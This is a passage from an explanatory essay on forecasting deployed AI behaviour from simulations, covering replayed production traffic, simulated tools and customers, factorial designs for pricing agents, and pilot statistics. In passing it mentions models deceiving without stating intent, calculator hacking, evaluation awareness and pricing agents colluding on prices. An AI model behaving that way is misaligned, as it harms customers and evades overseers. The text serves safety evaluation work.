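A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from production, or because people's conversations with the new model differ from those with the old one. After release, Williams and colleagues could separate the two by running GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own deployment:

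$$\frac{r_c(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r_c(5.4)} = \frac{r_c(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r_c(5.4)} \times \frac{r_c(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r_c(5.4 \to 5.4)}$$

In the first factor on the right, the model and the source of the conversations are the same, so any difference comes from the environment. In the second, the model and environment are the same, so any difference comes from the prefixes. The two factors can cancel partly or completely. For example, factors of 2 and 0.5 multiply to 1.

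The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was software that generated responses differently from the production system, a problem they have since fixed. Tools are another likely cause, because a model can misuse a browser in a simulation only if the simulated browser works much like the real one.

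The simulated GPT-5.4 received messages from real users, which are as realistic as text can be, and one of its rates was still wrong by a factor of 21. A researcher who pastes the retailer's whole policy into a pricing game changes the instructions but not the environment, and should expect similar errors.

A constant error in the environment distorts comparisons between simulated rates less than it distorts the rates themselves. For harassment, the simulation gave a rate of 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, but the realised rates were 56.0 and 63.4. Comparing GPT-5.4's simulated rate with GPT-5.2's realised rate would have suggested a fall of a third, whereas comparing the two simulated rates suggests hardly any change, which is much closer to the actual rise.

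The prefixes mattered less, perhaps because the models were similar and people used them in similar ways. Within a single deployment, rates often varied more from week to week than from model to model, so recent conversations are probably the best source. However, changes to the system prompt during those weeks may explain some of the variation.

### Tools, recognition and public data

The main test left out ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding tool Codex, and the API, which other companies' software uses to call OpenAI's models. The retailer's agents would probably use the API. The closest substitute for a test on API traffic is a separate experiment on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own employees.

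A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, and the results depend on files and services that have changed since the log was made. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used a second language model to simulate the tools' responses. They gave this second model the original session, the code from that time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only access to network services.

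A third model then saw one real and one simulated continuation of the same session and was asked which was real. It mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6 per cent of the time when the tool simulator had no extra information, and 49.5 per cent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing, when the simulator had all four kinds.

Simulated and real continuations may contain misbehaviour at different rates even if a model can't tell them apart, so their resemblance doesn't show that simulation predicts behaviour. GPT-5.4 did misbehave about as often in these simulations as in its real sessions, which gives some support for prediction. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the rates as matching "just about, within error bars". Williams and colleagues also give forecasts for GPT-5.5, but not the actual rates needed to check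 them.

Models also seldom recognise replayed conversations as tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of simulated ones as evaluations. It classified at least 98.9 per cent of traditional tests as evaluations, often because of their format.

Outsiders can't repeat the method with OpenAI's logs, so Williams and colleagues tried it with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from 1.75 to 2.44. The forecasts were still right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9 per cent of comparisons, against 50 per cent for guessing. This result is modest, but the conversations were up to three years old and involved much weaker models.

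### What changes when there are several agents?

Deployment simulation regenerates one response at a time. Williams and colleagues report that simulating further turns didn't noticeably improve their estimates in early experiments. That is plausible for a chat, where a new model replaces only one of the two parties and the person keeps asking for much the same things. But the retailer's three agents may all run on the model being replaced, in which case the new model would change both what each agent writes and what it reads.

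The following example is reasoning with invented numbers, not a finding. Each day, the tracking agent reports on rivals' prices, the promotions agent reads the report and sets prices, and the stock agent reads the prices and places orders. In the old model's logs, the tracker recommends matching a rival's higher price on 1 per cent of days, and the promotions agent raises a price on 1 per cent of days. Suppose the new model would behave as follows:

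- As tracker, it recommends matching on 20 per cent of days.
- As promotions agent, it raises a price half the time after such a recommendation and 1 per cent of the time otherwise.
- As stock agent, it cuts its order 60 per cent of the time after a price rise and 5 per cent of the time otherwise.

If the company replays single turns, the promotions agent reads the old tracker's reports, and the forecast rate is $0.01 \times 0.50 + 0.99 \times 0.01$, or about 1.5 per cent. In deployment, the agent reads the new tracker's reports, and the rate is $0.20 \times 0.50 + 0.80 \times 0.01$, or 10.8 per cent.

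| Behaviour of the new model | Forecast from single turns | Rate with all three agents live |
|---|---|---|
| Tracker recommends matching | 20% | 20% |
| Promotions agent raises a price | 1.5% | 10.8% |
| Stock agent cuts its order | 5.6% | 10.9% |

The replay measures every reaction correctly but still gets two of the three rates wrong. The agents produce the situations they react to, so the weights $w_s$ from the old logs no longer apply. The forecast from separate choices in the naming game was wrong for the same reason.

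In this example, the company could correct the forecast by replacing the old 1 per cent with the new 20 per cent, but it would have to know that the recommendation is the part of the report that matters. It would also need enough logged recommendations to measure the reaction, and a year of daily reports would contain only about four. If smaller orders then lead to shortages, and shortages to more price rises, the rates will keep changing, and the company can only find out where they settle by running the agents together.

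### Replaying a whole group

A better method for groups of agents would restore the whole system to some point in the log and then let every agent run. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, built software that does this for three common multi-agent frameworks. It records every call to a model or tool. To replay a run, it restarts the system and returns the recorded results up to a chosen point, after which all the agents run live. The replay stops if any request before that point differs from the original.

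Luan and colleagues used replay to study 536 failures on web tasks. The same failure recurred 68 per cent of the time when they reran a task from the beginning, and 81 per cent when they held the earlier part of the run fixed. So even with the same model and the same history, about one in five replays did not reproduce the failure. A company that replayed each failure once with a new model could easily mistake this randomness for an improvement.

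*Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) deals with the problem by adding unedited replays as controls. Its agents played 30 rounds of a social-deduction game, where players try to work out who is hiding a secret role. The researchers saved each game at the start of every day, then replayed the day with one speaker's messages reworded and let all the agents respond afresh. They compared the result with the control replays of the same day. *ReplayRCA* (2026) uses a similar "placebo" for single agents, putting the agent's original action back in place of a new one.

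Some studies replay only one decision. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) swapped or deleted a partner's message and measured the change in the agent's next move. For the retailer, such a test could show how the promotions agent reacts to a recommendation, but not how often the new tracker would make one.

Replacing the model makes a log go out of date quickly. *The Replay Gap* (2026) measured this with single agents by restoring a task midway and continuing it with either the same model or another one. Restoring the tasks produced only one mismatch in 11,702 replayed actions. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1, the new actions differed from the original ones by an average of 0.91 after an early switch from the larger model to the smaller one on the full-difficulty tasks, compared with 0.19 when the larger model carried on. Switching models produced a larger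 difference than keeping the same one in all 24 comparisons. Most later entries in the log therefore describe situations that the new model wouldn't have reached, and in a group of agents each changed action would also change what the others read.

All the multi-agent replays used games or benchmark tasks. Nobody seems to have published a study that replays a multi-agent system's production traffic with a new model and then compares the predicted behaviour with the system's behaviour after release.

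### Simulated customers

Once the agents run live, the log can't supply people's replies to new messages. If the new promotions agent asks the manager a question that the old one never asked, the log contains no reply. For this reason, *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), which replays conversations with some of the model's earlier answers altered, limits its conclusions to the user messages already written.

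Keeping the old messages can make a model look better or worse. According to *CONFETTI* (2025), a history of correct answers can show a model what to do next and inflate its later scores. *TurnFlow* (2026) found large changes in both directions when one model received another's conversation history. The alternative is to replace the real customer with a language model that can respond to the model being tested.

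In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and retail tasks, then gave the same tasks to 31 simulators. The same GPT-5.2 agent served everyone. It succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with people and up to 77.8 per cent of the time with simulators. The simulated customers were too easy to serve. Only 1 per cent of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29 per cent of people's, and GPT-4o was polite about three times as often. Simulators also tended to volunteer details, such as order numbers, that people left out.

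Specialised models trained to imitate people did no better overall. Telling a simulator how real customers behave improved some features but made it less like people overall. This was a small trial, so a better prompt may exist.

Simulations can understate or overstate an agent's success with real users. In Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues' *Lost in Simulation* (2026), an agent succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time with American users on the hardest retail tasks, which it had always failed with simulated users. On tasks where it had succeeded 60 per cent of the time with simulated users, it succeeded only 39 per cent of the time with Americans. Chance explains some of this, because the researchers sorted tasks by the results of five simulated runs, and an agent that fails a task five times in a row will often do better on a sixth attempt, whoever the user is.

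The differences between groups of people are harder to explain away. The agent's success rate was 50.6 per cent with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 per cent with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated users also represented the second group less accurately. A retailer that tested its agents only on simulated customers could therefore miss that the agents serve some real customers badly.

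An imperfect simulator may still rank systems correctly. The best evidence is *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026), which compared simulated and real conversations for four versions of a customer-service agent at the Brazilian bank Nubank. The simulated customers wrote far more than real ones. Only 22 per cent of them wrote 50 words or fewer in a whole conversation, compared with 89 per cent of customers in production. Even so, the simulation identified the best and worst versions and only swapped the middle two. A simpler simulator, which used the same scenarios with less planning, ranked the best version last.

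A random ordering of four versions would do at least this well one time in six, so this is encouraging but weak evidence. Alcobaça and colleagues also used the simulator to choose two changes, and in live tests these raised the share of customers who solved their problem without asking for a person by 4.9 and 8.8 percentage points. But the versions the simulator rejected never went live, so nobody knows whether any would have done better. The authors work for Nubank and the company that makes the simulator.

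### What the logs leave out

Only a company with logs of real traffic can replay them. OpenAI notes that laboratories usually can't share private conversations with outside researchers. The retailer owns its agents' logs but not those of its rivals, whose agents may be the ones its own collude with. Privacy also limits which logs a company can use. OpenAI left out temporary chats and users who hadn't agreed to the use of their data, and people may well discuss different things in the conversations they keep private.

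The graders can be wrong as well. OpenAI applies the same graders before and after release, so if they make an error consistently, a forecast can match their labels without predicting the behaviour. Some graders also rely on the model's written reasoning to show that it meant to deceive, so they will miss deception when the model doesn't write down its intent. In Zhou, Sun and colleagues' experiment, the benchmark's automatic check marked many conversations as failures, but participants judged 70.6 per cent of them successful.

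Detecting rare failures requires very large samples. OpenAI states that its method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has less than a 10 per cent chance of containing it. Replaying ordinary traffic would therefore be a poor way to anticipate an event like the Hugging Face attack.

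A new use has no past traffic to replay. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI reports that when some employees began using a model trained for long-running tasks, it failed in ways the company's existing tests hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from those failures. Before its three agents start work, the retailer will have years of sales records and emails between managers but no log of agents talking to each other, so its first real evidence may have to come from a staged release on a few products.

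## How should a test of transfer be designed?

A staged release can test the retailer's simulation as well as its agents, but only if the retailer writes down beforehand what the simulation predicts. With hundreds of runs to choose from, someone can nearly always find one that resembles whatever happened next. A proper test could go as follows:

1. Name the deployment and the claim, and state whether the claim concerns a direction, a ranking or a rate. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, point out that even the boundary of the system is hard to draw, because agents and the links between them may change after release.
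2. Fix the outcome measure. The company must be able to calculate it in the same way from a simulated run and from live records. An agent's private reasoning is a poor choice if the production system doesn't store it.
3. Build a series of versions. The smallest should be the game whose findings are in doubt, and the largest should match what the company will deploy, down to the wording of the prompts.
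4. Switch the components on and off in every combination, which statisticians call a factorial design.
5. Record the predictions, with a date, a margin of error and the result that would count as failure.
6. Compare the predictions with a pilot or with live data.

The existing component studies, such as Kanchi's, did something like the fourth step but had no deployment to compare with.

### Five sellers and eight configurations

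This example and its numbers are fictional. The retailer also runs an online marketplace, where it supplies a pricing agent to each of five independent businesses that sell the same kettle. All five agents use the same model. The retailer worries that they will settle on high prices, which would hurt customers and might draw the competition authority's attention. Its outcome measure is the margin, the percentage by which the average kettle price at the end of a run exceeds the wholesale cost. The sellers already enter their costs into the system, so the retailer can calculate the same margin from live sales.

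It varies three components:

- The system prompt has either five lines or the full policy, which forbids matching a rival's price.
- The agents have either no tools or a tool that lists possible prices with the expected profit for each.
- The agents' memory covers either the last round only or every earlier round.

This gives $2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$ configurations, or cells. The retailer runs each 30 times, and the table shows the average margins.

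| | No tools, no memory | Memory only | Tools only | Tools and memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-line prompt | 20 | 28 | 24 | 32 |
| Full policy prompt | 6 | 10 | 22 | 28 |

A main effect is the average change from switching one component on, across all settings of the others. The four cells with memory average 24.5 and the four without average 18, so the main effect of memory is 6.5 points. This is a fair summary because memory raised the margin by between 4 and 8 points in every comparison.

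The main effect of the policy prompt is −9.5 points, which is a bad summary. Without tools, the policy lowered the margin by 16 points on average, from 24 to 8. With tools, it lowered the margin by only 3, from 28 to 25. The difference between these two effects is the interaction:

$$(25 - 28) - (8 - 24) = 13 \text{ points}$$

The policy works until the agents get the tool, and then it hardly works. Testing one component at a time would have missed this. The smallest version has a margin of 20 points. Adding only the policy changes the margin by −14 points, adding only tools by +4, and adding only memory by +8. If these effects simply added up, the margin with everything switched on would be 18, but it is 28. A researcher who ran only the smallest and largest versions would have seen the margin rise and might have concluded that the policy was useless.

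Estimating an interaction takes more runs than estimating a main effect with the same precision. Suppose the margins of runs within each cell have a standard deviation of 10 points. A main effect compares 120 runs with 120 others, which gives a standard error of 1.3 points. The interaction compares four groups of 60 and has a standard error of 2.6 points, so matching the main effect's precision would take four times as many runs. The retailer can be confident about an interaction of 13 points but could easily miss one of 4.

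Each additional component also doubles the number of cells, so ten components would need 1,024. A company can run a carefully chosen fraction of them, but it then cannot separate some interactions from some main effects. I would test every combination of components that plausibly affect the same decision, as the policy and the pricing tool do here.

### Why runs are the unit, not agents

Each cell contains 150 final prices, five from each of its 30 runs, but these are not 150 independent observations. The five sellers in a run respond to one another, so if one happens to open with a high price, all five final prices may be high.

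The intraclass correlation measures this dependence. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) defines it for repeated tests of one agent, as the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks. Here the groups are runs instead of tasks. If the correlation is $\rho$ and each run has $m$ agents, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for independent agents by a factor called the design effect:

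$$1 + (m - 1)\rho = 1 + 4 \times 0.6 = 3.4$$

With a correlation of 0.6, the 150 agents carry as much information as $150 / 3.4 \approx 44$ independent ones. Ignoring the correlation would give a standard error of about 1.0 point for each cell, instead of the correct 1.8.

Adding sellers to each run would barely help. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) applies the same reasoning to teams of agents and calculates an effective team size, which can't exceed $1/\rho$ if the correlation $\rho$ stays constant as the team grows. At a correlation of 0.6, a run is equivalent to at most 1.67 independent agents, so thirty runs are equivalent to at most 50, even with a thousand sellers in each.

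*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineering students, calls the mistake pseudoreplication. It recommends finding the level at which the experiment draws its conditions independently, then summarising each unit at that level with one number. The table follows this rule by giving one margin per run.

Repeated runs can also be too similar to count as separate observations. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, collected 6,750 responses from each model to 225 short scenarios, with the models' randomness set close to zero. The repeats of a scenario were nearly identical, and counting them separately would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small. The retailer should therefore vary the starting prices, the demand and perhaps the product from run to run, and use the same set of variations in all eight cells.

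*Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) gives the best direct evidence on groups. Each run used eight copies of one Qwen model that differed only in their private briefings. The copies spent 30 rounds discussing how to divide a budget, except in control runs, where they received the same briefings but never talked. Every agent filled in a ten-question personality questionnaire before and after, and answers changed more among the agents that had talked. The extra change was about 0.92 points summed over five traits, or 0.18 points per trait on a five-point scale. It was nearly the same size in two unrelated budget scenarios.

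The choice of unit affected one of Zheng and colleagues' results. In one scenario, agents with briefings seemed to change their answers less than agents without. The p-value was 0.014 when the researchers counted agents but 0.125 when they counted runs, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Their evidence that interaction makes agents dependent is weaker than the title suggests. In one control, agents wrote down their own thoughts for as many calls as the interacting agents used to talk, and this reproduced about three quarters of the extra change. The remaining difference between talking and thinking alone was not significant. Interaction could also change every agent without making the agents in a run dependent on each other. The intraclass correlations, which measure this dependence directly, ranged from −0.079 to 0.129, with a design effect of at most 1.9. The highest value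 came from a condition in which the agents never interacted.

The correlation of 0.6 in the kettle example is therefore much higher than any that Zheng and colleagues measured. But their estimates are rough, because they had only five or eight runs in each of these conditions, and answers to a personality questionnaire depend less directly on the conversation than a seller's price does on its rivals' prices. The sellers in Anthropic's pricing experiment matched each other to the penny, which would give a correlation close to 1. The retailer doesn't need to know the correlation in advance if it counts independent runs, because its standard errors will then be valid whatever the correlation is. Counting agents gives valid standard errors only if the correlation is zero.

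### When nothing happens in 30 runs

Suppose that, with everything switched on, no seller proposes a price-fixing agreement in any of the 30 runs. The true rate could still be well above zero. To find the highest rate that the data leave plausible, the retailer can ask which rate $p$ would produce 30 clean runs only 5 per cent of the time:

$$(1 - p)^{30} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/30} \approx 0.095$$

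This one-sided 95 per cent bound allows a proposal in almost one run in ten. An analyst who treated the 150 agents as independent would get a bound of 2 per cent per agent, which is much more reassuring than the data justify. Lowering the per-run bound to below 1 per cent takes about 300 clean runs, and lowering it to below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000.

In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues recommend provoking rare failures rather than looking for them by repeating normal runs. The retailer could replace one seller with an agent that always proposes a cartel, then count how many of the other sellers join. This would show how the agents respond to a proposal, but not how often one of them would make it unprompted. The retailer would need both to estimate how common cartels are.

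### From simulation to pilot

The same report divides testing into four stages, ordered by how much harm a failure could do.

| Stage | What it involves | In the kettle example |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation and probing | Simplified scenarios that give first clues | The five-line game |
| Sandboxed testing | Realistic constraints, but complete isolation | The full agents on a copy of the marketplace |
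| Pilot | Limited real use with extra controls and oversight | A few dozen products, with a manager watching |
| Full deployment with monitoring | Checks for known failures, and ways to discover new ones | Every seller who wants an agent |

Reid and colleagues write that if two stages disagree, the company should investigate before going further. That is good advice, but the cause is hard to find when the prompts, tools, users and oversight all change between stages. The retailer can make it easier to find by repeating at least one configuration from the previous stage. If the five-line agents set the same prices in the sandbox as in the game, the move to the sandbox probably didn't cause the change in the full agents' behaviour.

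The stages make testing less dangerous, but for now each company has to set its own standard for how closely their results should agree. In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues acknowledge a "wide validity gap" between tests before release and behaviour afterwards, and call for new standards for evaluating multi-agent systems.

The extra oversight in a pilot should be measured separately because it can hide failures that will appear later. The 2026 report suggests planting known errors among the requests for approval and counting how many the reviewers catch. If the retailer's manager caught nine out of ten planted errors during the pilot but only five out of ten at her workload after release, the share she missed would be five times as high, even if the agents behaved exactly as before.

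A pilot also needs a unit of analysis. The retailer could choose 60 products, each with five competing sellers, and assign 20 at random to each of three configurations. Each product would then count as one observation, as a run does. A company that can't assign anything at random can divide its history into periods, as *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) did with Voat, a discussion site similar to Reddit. The study compared 30 simulated months, each from its own run, with 30 separate 30-day periods from the real site. Using many real periods shows how much the site varies as well as its average. But these periods were probably less independent than the runs, since many of the same people would have posted in several of them.

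### Direction, ranking and rate

Suppose the pilot gives the following margins, again with a standard deviation of 10 points, this time between products.

| Configuration | Simulation | Pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and memory, no tools | 10 | 9 |
| Policy and tools, no memory | 22 | 18 |
| Policy, tools and memory | 28 | 17 |

The simulation predicted the direction of the effect correctly. With the policy and memory in place, tools raised the margin by 18 points in the simulation and by 8 in the pilot (95 per cent interval about 2 to 14). One correct direction is weak evidence, because a coin toss would be right half the time. If the retailer had correctly predicted the directions of five separate effects, the chance of doing so by luck would be 1 in 32.

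The test only partly settles the ranking. The configuration without tools had the lowest margin in both settings, as predicted. The other two changed order, but their margins differed by only one point in the pilot, which is well within the noise. If the retailer only needs to know which configuration has the lowest margin, the simulation's result was correct. The retailer should have decided beforehand how small a difference would count as a tie.

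The simulation forecast rates badly for the full configuration, which mattered most. If the retailer had allowed an error of 5 points, two of the forecasts would have passed, but the one for the full configuration was off by 11 points. A forecast should also beat a simple alternative, such as assuming that margins will stay where they were before the retailer introduced the agents. OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour failed a similar test on average. If a company makes many forecasts with 90 per cent intervals, about nine in ten of those intervals should contain the real value.

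The retailer could reasonably use this simulation to decide whether to offer the tool, but shouldn't use it to tell the competition authority what the margins will be.

### Matching totals for the wrong reasons

A simulation can produce a correct total from the wrong individual behaviour. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) used language models to replay a large experiment in which people on a network repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with their neighbours. They labelled the two moves green and brown to make the models less likely to recognise a prisoner's dilemma. After trying nine models on a grid of 625 players, they continued with a version of Llama 4 because its average was closest to the human one. Some of the agreement in the totals therefore comes from this selection.

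On the grid, people cooperated 36.8 per cent of the time and the agents 29.1 per cent. Cooperation fell early and then levelled off in both groups. But individual agents varied much less than individual people, with a standard deviation of 6.9 points compared with 17.0. Their decision rules also differed. After defecting, agents on the grid responded to cooperative neighbours in the opposite way to people.

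Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues included a comparison with imaginary players who cooperate at random at the average human rate. On the grid, these players matched the spread of human behaviour about as well as the best simulation did. On a more uneven network, they matched it better than the language models did. A simulation should match human behaviour better than these players do before anyone credits it with capturing how individuals behave. Most of these comparisons relied on one run per condition, but the differences in decision rules held up in 20 repeated runs.

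*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) gave 11 older models the tasks from nine experiments on business decisions, such as ordering stock and bidding in auctions. The models often reproduced the direction of the human result, but in most experiments their answers had the wrong spread, often clustering around a few values. They had more trouble when a task involved several interacting agents. The models in this study stood in for people, whereas a test of deployed agents would compare the simulated agents with logs of the real ones. The simulated agents could fail in the same way, especially if they have different roles.

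In one of these tasks, four customers decide in turn whether to buy a product, and each purchase lengthens the delivery time for later customers. Some customers may know whether the product is good. The rest have to guess, and a long wait can be a good sign because it suggests that informed customers have already bought. Llama 8B and Qwen 7B reproduced the human result for longer waits. Yet their informed customers, who only had to compare two known payoffs, chose correctly 69 and 70 per cent of the time. The wait was therefore a poor guide to quality, and the uninformed customers may have been responding to something else.

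Zhang and colleagues recommend checking each role separately, including whether agents send the signals they should and whether others interpret them correctly. For the kettle sellers, the retailer could measure how often an agent raises its price after a rival does, and how often it takes the first price on the tool's list. Suppose the margin is 17 per cent in both the simulation and the marketplace, but the simulated agents follow their rivals' price rises while the marketplace agents take the tool's first price. Hiding rivals' prices would then lower margins in the simulation but not in the marketplace.

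If the retailer only wants to forecast next month's margin and plans no changes, a simulation that matches the totals may be enough. If it wants to know what a new policy or tool would do, the simulation needs to match the decision rules as well. Zhang and colleagues also compared human data sets with each other, which indicates how close a match anyone could expect. The retailer could compare two halves of its pilot in the same way.

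### Where does the safety factor come from?

When a simulation doesn't match the deployment, Reid and colleagues' rule of thumb is to correct its rate with a safety factor:

$$\text{deployment rate} = p \times n$$

If sellers discuss prices in 3 of 30 runs and the retailer sets $n$ at 3, it should plan for a rate of 30 per cent.

The formula fails when $p$ is zero or too high. If $p$ is zero, the predicted rate is also zero, although 30 clean runs are compatible with a rate of up to 9.5 per cent. The retailer can use that upper bound in place of $p$, which with a factor of 3 gives 28.5 per cent. This reflects the uncertainty better, but it mainly shows that 30 runs were too few. When $p$ is 50 per cent, the formula gives an impossible 150 per cent. Multiplying the odds instead avoids this, since odds of 1 to 1 become 3 to 1, or 75 per cent, but odds of zero still stay at zero.

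A larger problem is choosing $n$, because the company's confidence in the simulation doesn't come with a number attached. The only way to estimate $n$ is to look at past cases where the company knows both rates:

$$n_i = \frac{\text{real rate}_i}{\text{simulated rate}_i}$$

Suppose the retailer has nine such ratios and uses the largest. If the next case is of the same kind as the others, its ratio has a one in ten chance of being the largest of all ten, so the factor should be big enough nine times out of ten. With 19 past cases, it should be big enough 19 times out of 20. Without past cases, the retailer has to guess $n$.

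Even with past cases, a factor may not carry over from one behaviour to another. OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were almost exact for some behaviours but far too low for calculator hacking. The ratio is also undefined for any case where the simulated rate was zero. A company that leaves these cases out excludes the failures its simulation missed completely, so its factor will be too small.

### What psychologists learned from comparing pairs

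No company seems to have published a collection of such pairs for groups of agents, but psychologists have built one for their own experiments. Anderson, Lindsay and Bushman (1999), in *Research in the Psychological Laboratory*, compared the sizes of effects in the laboratory and in the field for 38 topics, including aggression, leadership style and memory. They took the figures from 21 meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. They found that the two sets of effects corresponded considerably, and concluded that laboratories had generally produced truths rather than trivialities.

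Mitchell (2012), in *Revisiting Truth or Triviality*, objected that this rested on a fairly small number of pairs, which varied considerably, and repeated the exercise with 217 comparisons from 82 meta-analyses. Agreement between laboratory and field results depended heavily on the research area. It was best in industrial-organisational psychology, which studies people at work, while effects from social psychology changed direction most often. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Great Results in the Psych Lab*, 30 of the 217 effects, about one in seven, pointed in opposite directions in the laboratory and the field. The overall correlation drops considerably without the studies of people at work.

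Large laboratory effects held up more reliably than small ones. According to an article in The Psychologist, small effects can change direction more easily, and social psychology has more of them. The same should apply to the kettles, so the retailer can put more trust in the direction of an 18-point effect than a 2-point effect, even if both are statistically significant in the simulation. Mitchell's results for workplaces concern people, so the fact that the agents work for a company is not enough reason to expect good transfer.

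*Do effect sizes in psychology laboratory experiments mean anything in reality*, however, argues that the size of a laboratory effect doesn't reliably predict its size elsewhere. *Unjustified generalization* gives the example of stereotype threat, in which a reminder of a negative stereotype about a group lowers its members' test scores. The effect appears to shrink as studies more closely resemble real high-stakes tests. Running versions of the simulation from minimal to full could reveal such a trend before a pilot. If the effect of the pricing tool shrinks with each realistic detail added, the retailer should expect it to be smaller still in the marketplace.

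These comparisons have two weaknesses that agent researchers should avoid. First, a correlation between laboratory and field effects doesn't show that the effects are the same size. If every effect were half as large in the field as in the laboratory, the correlation would be perfect but every forecast of size would be wrong. Second, the paired results cover only topics that someone chose to study in both settings. A company can avoid the second weakness by recording each prediction before the pilot and keeping the ones that fail.

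Mitchell advised judging external validity "finding by finding, setting by setting". With agents the model matters too, because a company may replace it before collecting nine pairs. The company could then rerun a few of its old simulations with the new model and compare the results with the first weeks of live data. If the ratios are similar to the old ones, the earlier pairs are probably still useful; otherwise, the company has to start collecting again.
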